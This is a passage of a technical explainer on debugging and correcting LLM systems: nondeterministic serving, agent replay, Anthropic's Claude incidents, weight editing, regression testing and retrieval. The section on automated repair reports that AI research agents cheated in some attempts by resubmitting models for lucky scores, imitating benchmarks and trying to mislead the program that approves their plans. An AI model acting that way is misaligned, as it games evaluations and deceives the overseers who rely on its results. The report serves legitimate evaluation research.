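| FP32 throughout | Batch size and GPU type, nearly always | 4.2 to 13.1 times as slow per token, by Zhu and colleagues' measurements |
| HEAL | GPU type, for the final answer | 70% to 120% more time per token |
| ReproFuse | Batch size, and nearly always GPU type | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

Zhu and colleagues argue that most users don't need identical bits, because the final answer rarely flips while the numerical error stays below a threshold. Cooper and colleagues found no such threshold. In their data, ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many flips, and only exact agreement gives none. Zhu and colleagues counted a flip when the choice on a multiple-choice medical question changed, whereas Cooper and colleagues counted one when any token changed. The looser standard may be enough for an engineer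 checking a diagnosis code, but one different token in an agent's database query can matter.

Even with ReproFuse, the text generated for one problem differed between GPUs, which Cooper and colleagues traced to a kernel they hadn't replaced. Getting identical results on chips from different manufacturers is still an open problem. That matters for a company like Anthropic, which serves Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. *Hawkeye* (2026) offers investigators another method, which reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix units bit for bit on an ordinary processor but is much slower.

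### How many runs to make

A shop that rents its model from a provider can't choose the kernels. It has to repeat the request and count. If an error appears in a share $r$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

For a 95% chance of seeing an error that appears in 2% of runs, the engineer needs $0.98^n$ to be at most 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} = 148.3$$

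That means 149 runs. If all 149 are clean, the error rate is probably below about 2%, by the same $3/n$ rule as for a benchmark run without errors. The error may still be there, because a system that errs in 1% of runs has a 22% chance of producing 149 clean ones. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 clean runs.

It helps to look first for conditions that make the error frequent. If a document in the context raises the error rate from 2% to 40%, six runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and every later experiment needs fewer runs.

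Sometimes the engineer can avoid most of the repeated runs by reading the token probabilities, if the provider returns them. Suppose the assistant writes "you have 30 days", and "60" had a 2% probability in place of "30". The engineer then learns from one run roughly what 149 runs would have shown. Fu and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut for estimating the effect of numerical variation. The method misses errors that begin earlier in the answer, for example when the model takes a different line of reasoning.

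The formula also assumes that each run has the same chance of failing. An error might affect a quarter of the answers from one small server pool, like the faulty one that received 0.8% of the shop's requests. The engineer would then need about 1,500 runs through the normal route for a 95% chance of seeing the error, but only 11 sent straight to that pool. If the system keeps sending the same user to the same server, 1,500 requests from one account might all go to a healthy server.

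### Isolating the cause

Once an error recurs at a known rate, the engineer can start to narrow down its cause. For the 60-day answer, the engineer first replays the trace by sending the recorded context, including the prompt, documents and tool results, directly to the same version of the model. If the model gives the wrong answer again, the engineer can set the search and the tools aside for the moment and experiment with the context. If it never does, the trace may be incomplete, or the provider may have changed the serving layer.

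Holding the context fixed is harder than it sounds. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, inserts a date into the hidden system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received different text, which produced apparent differences of up to 37.6% between GPUs that would otherwise have shown none. An engineer should compare the contexts of the two runs character by character before suspecting the hardware.

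The next step is to shorten the input. Suppose the context contains 16 retrieved passages and the error appears in 70% of runs. The engineer removes half the passages and tries again. Three runs without the error are fairly good evidence that the remaining half doesn't cause it, because an error this frequent would be absent from all three only 2.7% of the time. Four halvings reduce 16 passages to one. The method fails if two passages cause the error only in combination, or if the length of the input is the cause. Then the error disappears whichever half the engineer removes, which suggests one of these two causes.

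The engineer then swaps one component at a time between the faulty system and an earlier version that worked, ideally in both directions. Putting the old component into the faulty system should stop the error, and putting the new component into the working system should start it. Suppose the shop added a prompt line telling the assistant to mention the most generous offer available, and in the same week added the members' policy page to the search index. Removing either change stops the 60-day answers, so each looks like the cause. The engineer has to add each change separately to the working version to find that neither produces the error by itself.

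If there are too many components to try, the engineer can search the history of changes, which has to include prompts, documents, model versions and server settings as well as code. With 64 changes between a working version and a faulty one, testing the middle version shows which half contains the change that introduced the error, and repeating this finds the change in six tests. If the error appears in only 2% of runs, though, a faulty version has a 5% chance of producing 149 clean runs in a row, which would send the search into the wrong half. Keeping the risk over all six tests to 5% takes about 236 runs per test, or 1,416 altogether.

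### Replaying an agent

An agent's run also depends on websites, databases and other tools, which change. Suppose the shop's agent issued a wrong refund on Tuesday after reading the order record and the courier's tracking page. By Friday, the order is marked "refunded" and the courier has deleted the page. Running the agent again would test how it handles a different situation. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot restore the old page.

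To replay an agent's run, an engineer runs its code again while replay software intercepts each call to the model or a tool and returns the recorded response. The software in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) finds the right response by computing a fingerprint of the whole request, including the system message and the tool definitions. If an engineer changes one word of the prompt, the fingerprint no longer matches and the software has no stored response to return.

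*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for an exact replay. The task, code and settings must be the same. The agent's code must always do the same thing given the same inputs. The recording must include everything that affected the run, including the order in which several agents acted. And the software must check each request against the recording before it returns the stored result. The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because the replay never calls it.

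The main limit of a full replay is that it can't show how often the model would make the same choice again. *The Log is the Agent* calls a successful strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", but that is true only of the code around the model.

To investigate causes, engineers need to run part of the agent live. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes one way to do this, called cut-point replay. In one of its six test incidents, a user wants to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the trading tool reads 1,000 as the number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. The replay returns the model's recorded order and runs the tool live. The original tool makes the same sale again, while a tool with a limit on the order's value blocks it. If the replay also took the tool's result from the recording, it would show the $190,000 sale whichever tool was installed. The same method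 works for another incident, in which the amount of a refund came from the order number.

Chawla and Koul also altered the six repaired tools in 192 small ways to see which faults the replays would catch. The replays caught 51, including every alteration that allowed the recorded unsafe action. Another 110 were undetectable because each recording contains only one input, which never triggers the altered behaviour. The incidents are short, the models in them are simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, repairs and tests together, so the study shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would work with a real agent that loops and retries. A tool that runs live can do real damage, so engineers should connect it to a test copy of the database.

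If a changed agent makes a call that the original run didn't, there is no recorded response to return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a replay needs an explicit rule for such calls. The shop could stop the replay and report the mismatch, which is safe but often ends the investigation early. If it has kept a copy of Tuesday's order database, it can let the agent query that instead. It then has to reset the copy after each run, or the refund issued in the first run will already be in the database when the second begins.

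To find the step that caused a failure, engineers can edit one step of a recorded run and see whether the later actions change. *Causal Agent Replay* does this and reports how often a replayed action matches the recorded one. If unedited replays match the recording only 60% of the time, a different action after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused the difference.

### The three faults behind Claude's worse answers

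In August and September 2025, Anthropic faced many of these difficulties at once. Three faults overlapped, affecting different models on different machines.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September |
| Very unlikely tokens sometimes received high probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
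| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback for Haiku on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September, later for Sonnet 4 |

The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests over servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the original, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

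Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Even if it had, a search of the change history would have led first to that change, which only sent more traffic to a fault introduced 24 days earlier.

The corrupted output was easier to recognise because Thai characters in an English answer are hard to explain as anything else. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

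The December 2024 workaround had hidden the compiler bug. The engineers first attributed the missing top tokens to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some steps to FP32 to save time, so two parts of the program could select different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025 the engineers reproduced this mismatch in a short program, rewrote the code that selects tokens, and removed the workaround.

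The mismatch was real, but a second fault remained in a routine called approximate top-k. This routine finds the most probable tokens quickly and is supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The engineers had reproduced one cause of the symptom and assumed it was the only one. Testing the new code at many batch sizes without the workaround might have exposed the second fault.

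The fault was very hard to study because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers eventually isolated the fault in a short piece of code that gave the right result on an ordinary processor, which let them report it to the compiler's developers. Anthropic switched to an exact version of the routine and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

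Anthropic doesn't say why it couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4. The most likely explanation is that its engineers never recreated the right combination of batch size, configuration and surrounding operations. But the bug may never have affected Sonnet 4, which had both of the other faults at the same time. Either of those could account for the complaints about the model. Rolling back was sensible whether or not the bug affected it.

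Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The evaluations were also noisy. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, about four tasks in a 500-task benchmark are affected. Even if all four failed, the score would fall by 0.8 points, well within the ±3.5 points of sampling error for a score near 80%. Anthropic also wasn't running its quality evaluations continuously on the production system, where the misrouting took place. It has said it will start doing this, using tests that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions.

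### Should serving be deterministic?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should treat numerical nondeterminism as a bug. It says that people who accept a little more randomness because the system is already probabilistic stop investigating small differences, some of which are symptoms of real faults. Anthropic's experience supports this. If the same request had always produced the same output on a healthy server, a single different answer would have been evidence of a fault. Cooper and colleagues add that automated tests need identical outputs to distinguish a change in behaviour from numerical noise, and that banks and hospitals may have to reproduce a model's exact response for an auditor.

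Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view. A language model can give many different outputs to the same prompt, some more likely than others, and they argue that evaluating one repeatable answer hides most of them. Rare but dangerous outputs may appear only after many samples, and a model that looks reliable on one wording of a question may often fail on a paraphrase. Determinism also means an attacker who finds a harmful prompt can rely on it working every time.

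If the shop's assistant assigns a probability of 51% to "30 days" and 49% to "60 days", greedy decoding always gives the correct answer, "30 days", and a test records no errors. A small change to the prompt could make "60 days" more likely, and then every customer who asks would get the wrong answer. Sampling 200 answers to the question beforehand would reveal the danger.

Most of these objections are to greedy decoding, though, which deterministic serving doesn't require. LMSYS's deterministic mode for SGLang allows sampling above temperature zero and gives the same output for the same request and seed. An engineer can use 200 different seeds to measure the range of answers, then reproduce any wrong one exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical output is very useful for debugging and regression tests, but by default they want the distribution of outputs, the meaning of the answers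 and the system's compliance with safety rules to stay the same. That seems the right standard for measuring quality, because a system can be repeatable and still be wrong, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) also stresses.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about speed. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower. A company that follows this advice will debug on different kernels from the ones its customers use. This works well for errors that come from the prompt, the documents or the model, but an error that comes from the normal kernels may disappear when an engineer switches to the deterministic ones.

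## Choosing and checking a correction

Once an engineer has reproduced the 60-day answer and traced it to one layer of the system, the shop can choose a correction. It often needs both a quick correction that stops the harm and a slower one that removes the cause.

### Seven corrections, from fastest to slowest

A rollback puts an earlier version of the prompt, harness or model back into service. It takes minutes to hours, but it's only possible if the team has kept that version. Engineers can't roll back a policy page that a colleague has overwritten, for example, if no earlier copy was stored. A rollback removes every error the new version introduced, including those nobody has noticed, but it also brings back every error the new version had fixed. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. Engineers can undo a rollback by releasing the new version again.

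Changed instructions can take effect on the next request, although testing them properly takes days. A line such as "Members have 60 days, everybody else has 30" usually works even for questions worded in ways the engineer never thought of, and deleting it undoes the change. But a line in the system prompt goes into every conversation, so it may also change answers unrelated to returns.

An output filter or rule is a program that checks each answer or action and blocks those that break a condition. An engineer can often write one in a day. It works reliably, but only on the cases it covers. A rule that blocks "60 days" would miss "two months", and it would also block correct answers to members. Rules suit actions better than text, because a program can easily compare a refund amount with the order. Engineers can undo a rule by switching it off.

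When a document or tool has given the model wrong information, correcting that source removes the cause. A corrected policy page takes effect when the search index picks it up, and a repaired tool when engineers release it, so either may take hours or days. The correction affects the answer to every question that depends on the page or tool. It can break workarounds for the fault, such as a prompt instruction to ignore the membership field. Restoring the old version undoes the correction. Retrieval grounding can also supply facts that the model lacks.

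Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it further on examples of the right behaviour. It can change habits that instructions don't reliably fix, such as guessing when no document answers the question. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs small models automatically. Its training runs take 2 to 30 minutes, but collecting and checking the examples by hand may take weeks.

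How far the training generalises depends on those examples. For each difficult case, Pioneer Agent adds a hard negative, which is a similar case with a different right answer. If a non-member asks the shop about headphones after five weeks, the right answer is "no", so the shop could add a member who asks the same thing and should be told "yes". If the shop trained the model only on the first case, the model might learn to refuse everyone. Training can also erase older abilities, so when Pioneer Agent improves a model that already has special training, it takes 10–20% of the new training set from the old one. The only dependable way to undo fine-tuning is to restore a saved copy of the old weights.

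Direct editing changes a single stored fact by calculating a change to the model's weights, which the editor must be able to access. The calculation is fast, but checking for side effects takes longer. Retraining, the slowest correction, builds a new model from corrected data over weeks or months. It can remove errors that come from the training data, but it may also change any other behaviour, so the new model needs a complete evaluation. The developer can undo retraining by keeping the old model in service. A shop that rents its model can't edit the weights or retrain the model, so it has to wait for the provider's next release.

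The layer at fault narrows the choice:

| Layer at fault | To limit the harm | To remove the cause | What to recheck most carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Roll back the prompt | Rewrite or delete the line | Unrelated tasks that use the same prompt |
| Documents or search | Take down the wrong page | Correct the page or the search | Other questions that relied on the page |
| Tool | Send these cases to a person | Repair the code | Every kind of record the tool reads |
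| Harness | Roll back the build | Repair the code | Long and resumed conversations |
| Serving | Send traffic to healthy servers | Repair the software | Each server pool separately |
| Model | Add an instruction or a rule | Fine-tune, or change models | Everything |
| The standard itself | Tell users what to expect | Decide what the right output is | Old test results, under the new standard |

### How weight editing works

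The best-known early method of weight editing is ROME, or rank-one model editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and ran each one in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers store all its internal states.
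2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the last run, they repeat the corruption but put back one stored state, at one layer and one token, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, contributed up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, which moves information between tokens.

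ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward part as a lookup table. A vector $k$, the key, represents the subject. Multiplying it by $W$ produces another vector, the value, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. To change a fact, the editor needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a new value $v_*$. ROME gets the key by averaging the subject's vectors after 50 short random openings. It finds the value by searching for a vector that makes the new answer likely but barely changes how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". It then changes the matrix to

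$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

The formula also explains the side effects. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the same vector $v_* - Wk_*$, multiplied by

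$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

If this fraction is zero, the edit doesn't affect the other subject. If it is 0.6 for a similar tower, the edit adds 60% of the same change to what the model retrieves about that tower. Using $C$ minimizes the total disturbance to ordinary keys but can't eliminate it.

In tests of ROME with false facts, the new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and for 96.4% of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, the right answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. These scores only measure which of two answers was more probable, which is easier to get right than writing a correct answer. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a research tool. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's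 landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

### Four tests of an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by four tests. The first three examples below come from a benchmark in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The edited fact is that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola.

| Test | Example question | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Success (reliability) | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
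| Rewordings (generalisation) | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| No effect elsewhere (locality) | When was the clock tower built in London? | The same answer as before the edit |
| Correct consequences (portability) | Who was Horacio Coppola's wife? | Grete Stern |

Each score is the share of test questions with the right result. Early papers reported success rates of around 96%. Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, using a fresh copy of the model for each edit. The average success rate was 38.5%.

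Most of the gap came from the older tests. Many used teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies each correct token before the model predicts the next, so one mistake can't lead to another. They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer. With the editing method ROME on Llama-3-8b, 95.4% of answers were right when cut off this way, but 47.8% were right when the output ran until the model ended it. Edited models often gave the right name and then repeated it endlessly or added something false.

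### What many successive edits do

A company that corrects facts by editing weights will make many edits to the same model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate across methods was about 9% after 1,000 successive edits. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, succeeded about 40% of the time, while the other methods averaged about 3%. But FT-M left the model's answers to unrelated questions intact at most 20% of the time. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, preserved all the unrelated answers but corrected about 2% of the errors.

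Newer methods do better, though not by enough. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared editors with SCR, a simple method that leaves the weights alone and retrieves the corrected fact as text. These are some of their results after successive edits to a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Success | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
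|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

AlphaEdit, a recent method designed to protect a model's other knowledge, roughly halved the edited model's score on unrelated questions. Reasoning models are especially hard to edit because they may start with the new fact and then reason their way back to the old one. Edited weights do have one advantage over retrieval, since they don't slow down each answer.

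Ren and colleagues also propose an explanation for the damage. A model's internal representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the representation by $c_k$ in direction $k$, the size of the shift relative to the normal signal is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ measures how strongly the representations of $n$ sample inputs vary in that direction. In one layer of Llama 3.1, $\sigma$ is about 75 million times as large in the strongest direction as in the weakest, so a shift that is negligible in the first can overwhelm the second. They call this a hypothesis that experiments could refute. Larger relative shifts went with worse results for ROME, but not clearly for AlphaEdit.

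Edits can also pass the usual tests without fully replacing the old answer. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B and offered the model the old and new answers as options. With the editor RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer 72.5% of the time when asked openly but chose it from the options only 41.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% before any editing. With AlphaEdit, it chose the new answer from the options 79.4% of the time. But when the researchers used AlphaEdit to restore true facts that they had replaced with false ones, the model chose the true answer only 56.8% of the time. Restoring a saved copy of the weights is therefore a safer way to undo an edit than editing the old fact back in.

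Editing a model's knowledge can make it worse at judging retrieved documents. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a gentle form of fine-tuning. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't change. But its accuracy on questions about facts that hadn't been edited fell from 59.2% to 47.1% when it was given a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. In three of the five combinations of model and method tested, the MMLU score fell to the level of random guessing, while the edits still scored 100% for success. The paper is a preprint by one author, and real searches rarely return such a misleading mix of documents.

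Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that every method it tested on models that process images got worse with successive edits, and sharply worse after only 50. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains the model on stories containing the new facts, and reports stable results over five batches of edits with no loss on MMLU. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval or continued fine-tuning can outperform specialised editors on a benchmark of more than 500,000 questions drawn from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts.

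Nearly all of this research uses small open models, so the results might differ for the largest ones. For now, weight editing is a poor way to correct what a model says about a shop's return policy, which changes often and already exists as a document.

### Three improvements that made Claude Code worse

Each of the three faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 began as an attempted fix. In February, Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with reasoning effort set to high by default. The model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so on 4 March the company lowered the default to medium.

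When users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find by adding a notice at startup and a selector. This did little to correct the problem because most users stayed on the medium default. The company restored the high default on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. Anthropic's servers cache recently processed input so that they don't have to process it again. After an idle hour, the cached copy of a conversation has expired, so the engineers decided to delete the old reasoning at that point to leave less text to process.

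The bug that repeated this deletion on every later turn left only the latest block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. As the agent continued, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change was meant to save money but probably cost more, because the deletions stopped later requests from matching the cache. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

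The bug had gone undetected in human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and the fix came on 10 April.

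Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. That is encouraging, but a test on one known bug doesn't measure how often such a reviewer would raise false alarms.

The third change was a prompt line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April to correct the new model's tendency to write a lot.

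Earlier tests had missed the 3% drop. Engineers found it through an ablation, in which they removed lines of the prompt to see what each one contributed. The drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and on 20 April Anthropic removed the line that limited the text between tool calls. Anthropic doesn't explain how the limit caused the drop, but shortening this text may have removed plans and observations that the model uses in later steps, as well as unnecessary text.

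Ablation is simple but takes a lot of computing. For a prompt with 40 lines and a suite of 500 tasks, an engineer must run the suite 41 times, or 20,500 tasks in total. At the usual 5% threshold, about two harmless lines would look significant by chance, so the engineer should retest any suspicious line on new tasks. In Anthropic's case, the drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the company hasn't published the number of tasks or the results of the other tests. Removing the line quickly was still sensible, because the change was easy to undo and a wordy answer does less harm than bad code.

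Removing one line at a time can also miss faults that involve several lines. If two lines both forbid long explanations, removing either leaves the other in force, so both look harmless. Anthropic says the length limit did damage in combination with other prompt changes. The same line might do no harm in another prompt, so engineers need to repeat the ablation after major changes to the prompt or model.

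Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. Changes that might lower quality will also run for a while before wider release, known as a soak period, and then roll out gradually. More of its staff will use the public version, which should make it harder for internal experiments to hide a bug.

### How to verify a fix

Suppose the shop's engineer has removed the 2023 policy page that caused the 60-day answer. The checks should start with the original case and widen from there:

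1. Run the original question again, often enough to rule out luck. The search has to run live, because the recorded trace still contains the old page.
2. Try rewordings, such as "Is it too late to send back the headset I got in early February?", along with misspelt and Spanish versions.
3. Try neighbouring cases whose right answers may differ, such as a member with the same headphones, a purchase 29 days ago and one 31 days ago. A correction that goes too far will usually show up here.
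4. Run the full regression suite.
5. Release the fix in stages, and keep the old version ready.

A regression suite is a set of tests for what the system should keep doing correctly. A useful one contains errors that engineers have fixed, a random sample of ordinary requests, and rare actions that would be expensive to get wrong, such as large refunds. Somebody has to update its stored answers whenever the policy changes.

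The shop also needs a rule for how many failures to tolerate. When Pioneer Agent repairs a model already in use, it rejects a new version that gets more than two previously correct examples wrong. If outputs vary between runs, this rule can reject even an unchanged system. For example, if a suite has 500 tests and the current system fails each one in 1% of runs, it would fail five tests on average and pass the two-failure rule only about one time in eight. The shop should run the old version alongside the new one and compare their failures. It should set a limit of zero only for errors that must never happen, such as paying a refund into the wrong account.

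Adding only the failed case to the suite leads to overfitting, where a fix works on the test but not beyond it. An engineer could make the headphones question pass by adding a prompt line that says headphones have a 30-day return window. The next customer, who asks about a kettle, would still be told 60 days. And if the right answer is "no" in every failed case the shop adds, a system that refuses all returns will pass every new test.

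For each failure, the shop should therefore add several rewordings and neighbouring cases, and hide some of them from the person who writes the fix. Experiments on training support this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that improvements in a model's score on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

### Automated repair

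Choosing a correction, training a model and testing it again takes skilled people a lot of time, so researchers have begun to give the work to AI agents. In a study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included sycophancy, claims that a source doesn't support, and confident answers where the model should have admitted uncertainty.

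For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate program. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks counted towards the score but couldn't see the test questions. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed:

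$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%.

The program also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for the new score lay entirely below the original model's, so a method that caused a small real loss could still pass.

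For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's results on another benchmark, which was unknown to the agents. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models corrected with these methods did better than the original model in almost all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven behaviours the researchers made proposals for. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison.

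In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training needed only about 2,400 examples, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of conversations used to calculate the score.

A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

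The study's main limitation is that every target behaviour already had good benchmarks. An engineer dealing with a new kind of error has to build the tests first, which may be the harder part. The capability tests covered only three areas, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive later training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes another danger in research where results are hard to judge. Both the agents and the people supervising them might miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a repair that doesn't work.

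Pioneer Agent works on narrower problems, such as a small model that sorts customer requests. It starts with answers that a person or another model has marked as wrong. It groups these errors, tests the model to confirm each weakness, and builds training data from corrected answers, hard negatives and older examples. It then retrains the model and checks it on both the errors and a regression set.

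A plausible correction can make a model much worse. In seven test scenarios, simple retraining on the logs lowered the score by up to 43 points, while Pioneer Agent improved the model or left its performance unchanged. In another test, Pioneer Agent raised the model's accuracy at recognising what customers wanted from 84.9% to 99.3%.

But the logs in the seven scenarios were synthetic, and the two "production-style" deployments used tasks from public benchmarks. Fastino Labs, which developed the agent, also designed the seven-scenario benchmark. A company with real logs would have to deal with graders that mark good answers as wrong, customers whose requests change, and errors caused by a faulty document or tool. Retraining the model on that last kind of error could teach it to work around a fault that should be fixed in the document or tool itself.

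## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

Weight editing is badly suited to changing facts, so a shop does better to keep its return policy in a document that the system looks up whenever a customer asks. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and showed that they could update the model's answers by swapping in a newer index, without further training.

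Retrieval can also supply facts that no public model was trained on, such as the shop's own rules. The system can cite the page it used, so anyone who doubts an answer can check it against that page. But in a survey of 27 markets for the Reuters Institute's 2026 report on news, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. So the company that runs the system has to do most of the checking.

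### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the customer has mentioned his headphones and then writes, "Can I still send them back?" A typical system takes six steps to answer, and it carries out the first long before he asks.

1. A program splits the shop's documents into passages of perhaps 200 words and stores them in an index. With each passage it stores a title, a date and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
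2. A model rewrites the customer's message as a search that makes sense by itself, such as "return window for headphones bought 5 February".
3. The search compares the embedding of this query with those of the passages and returns perhaps 50 candidates. Many systems add a keyword search, which is better at finding product codes. A slower and more accurate model, the reranker, then scores the candidates, and the system keeps the best five.
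4. The harness puts the five passages into the context, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
5. The model writes the answer and marks which passage supports each statement.
6. A checker splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with the passage it cites. The checker can be a program, another model or a person.

Many systems skip the last step, and simple ones also search only once. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems, that these simple systems cannot correct a poor first search. In newer designs, the model decides when to search, looks at the results and can search again with different words. This can make up for a badly phrased query, but a false conclusion from one round can also distort every later one.

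### Finding the stage at fault

To test the stages separately, the shop needs a set of questions for which somebody has marked the passage that contains the answer.

| Stage | Characteristic error | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
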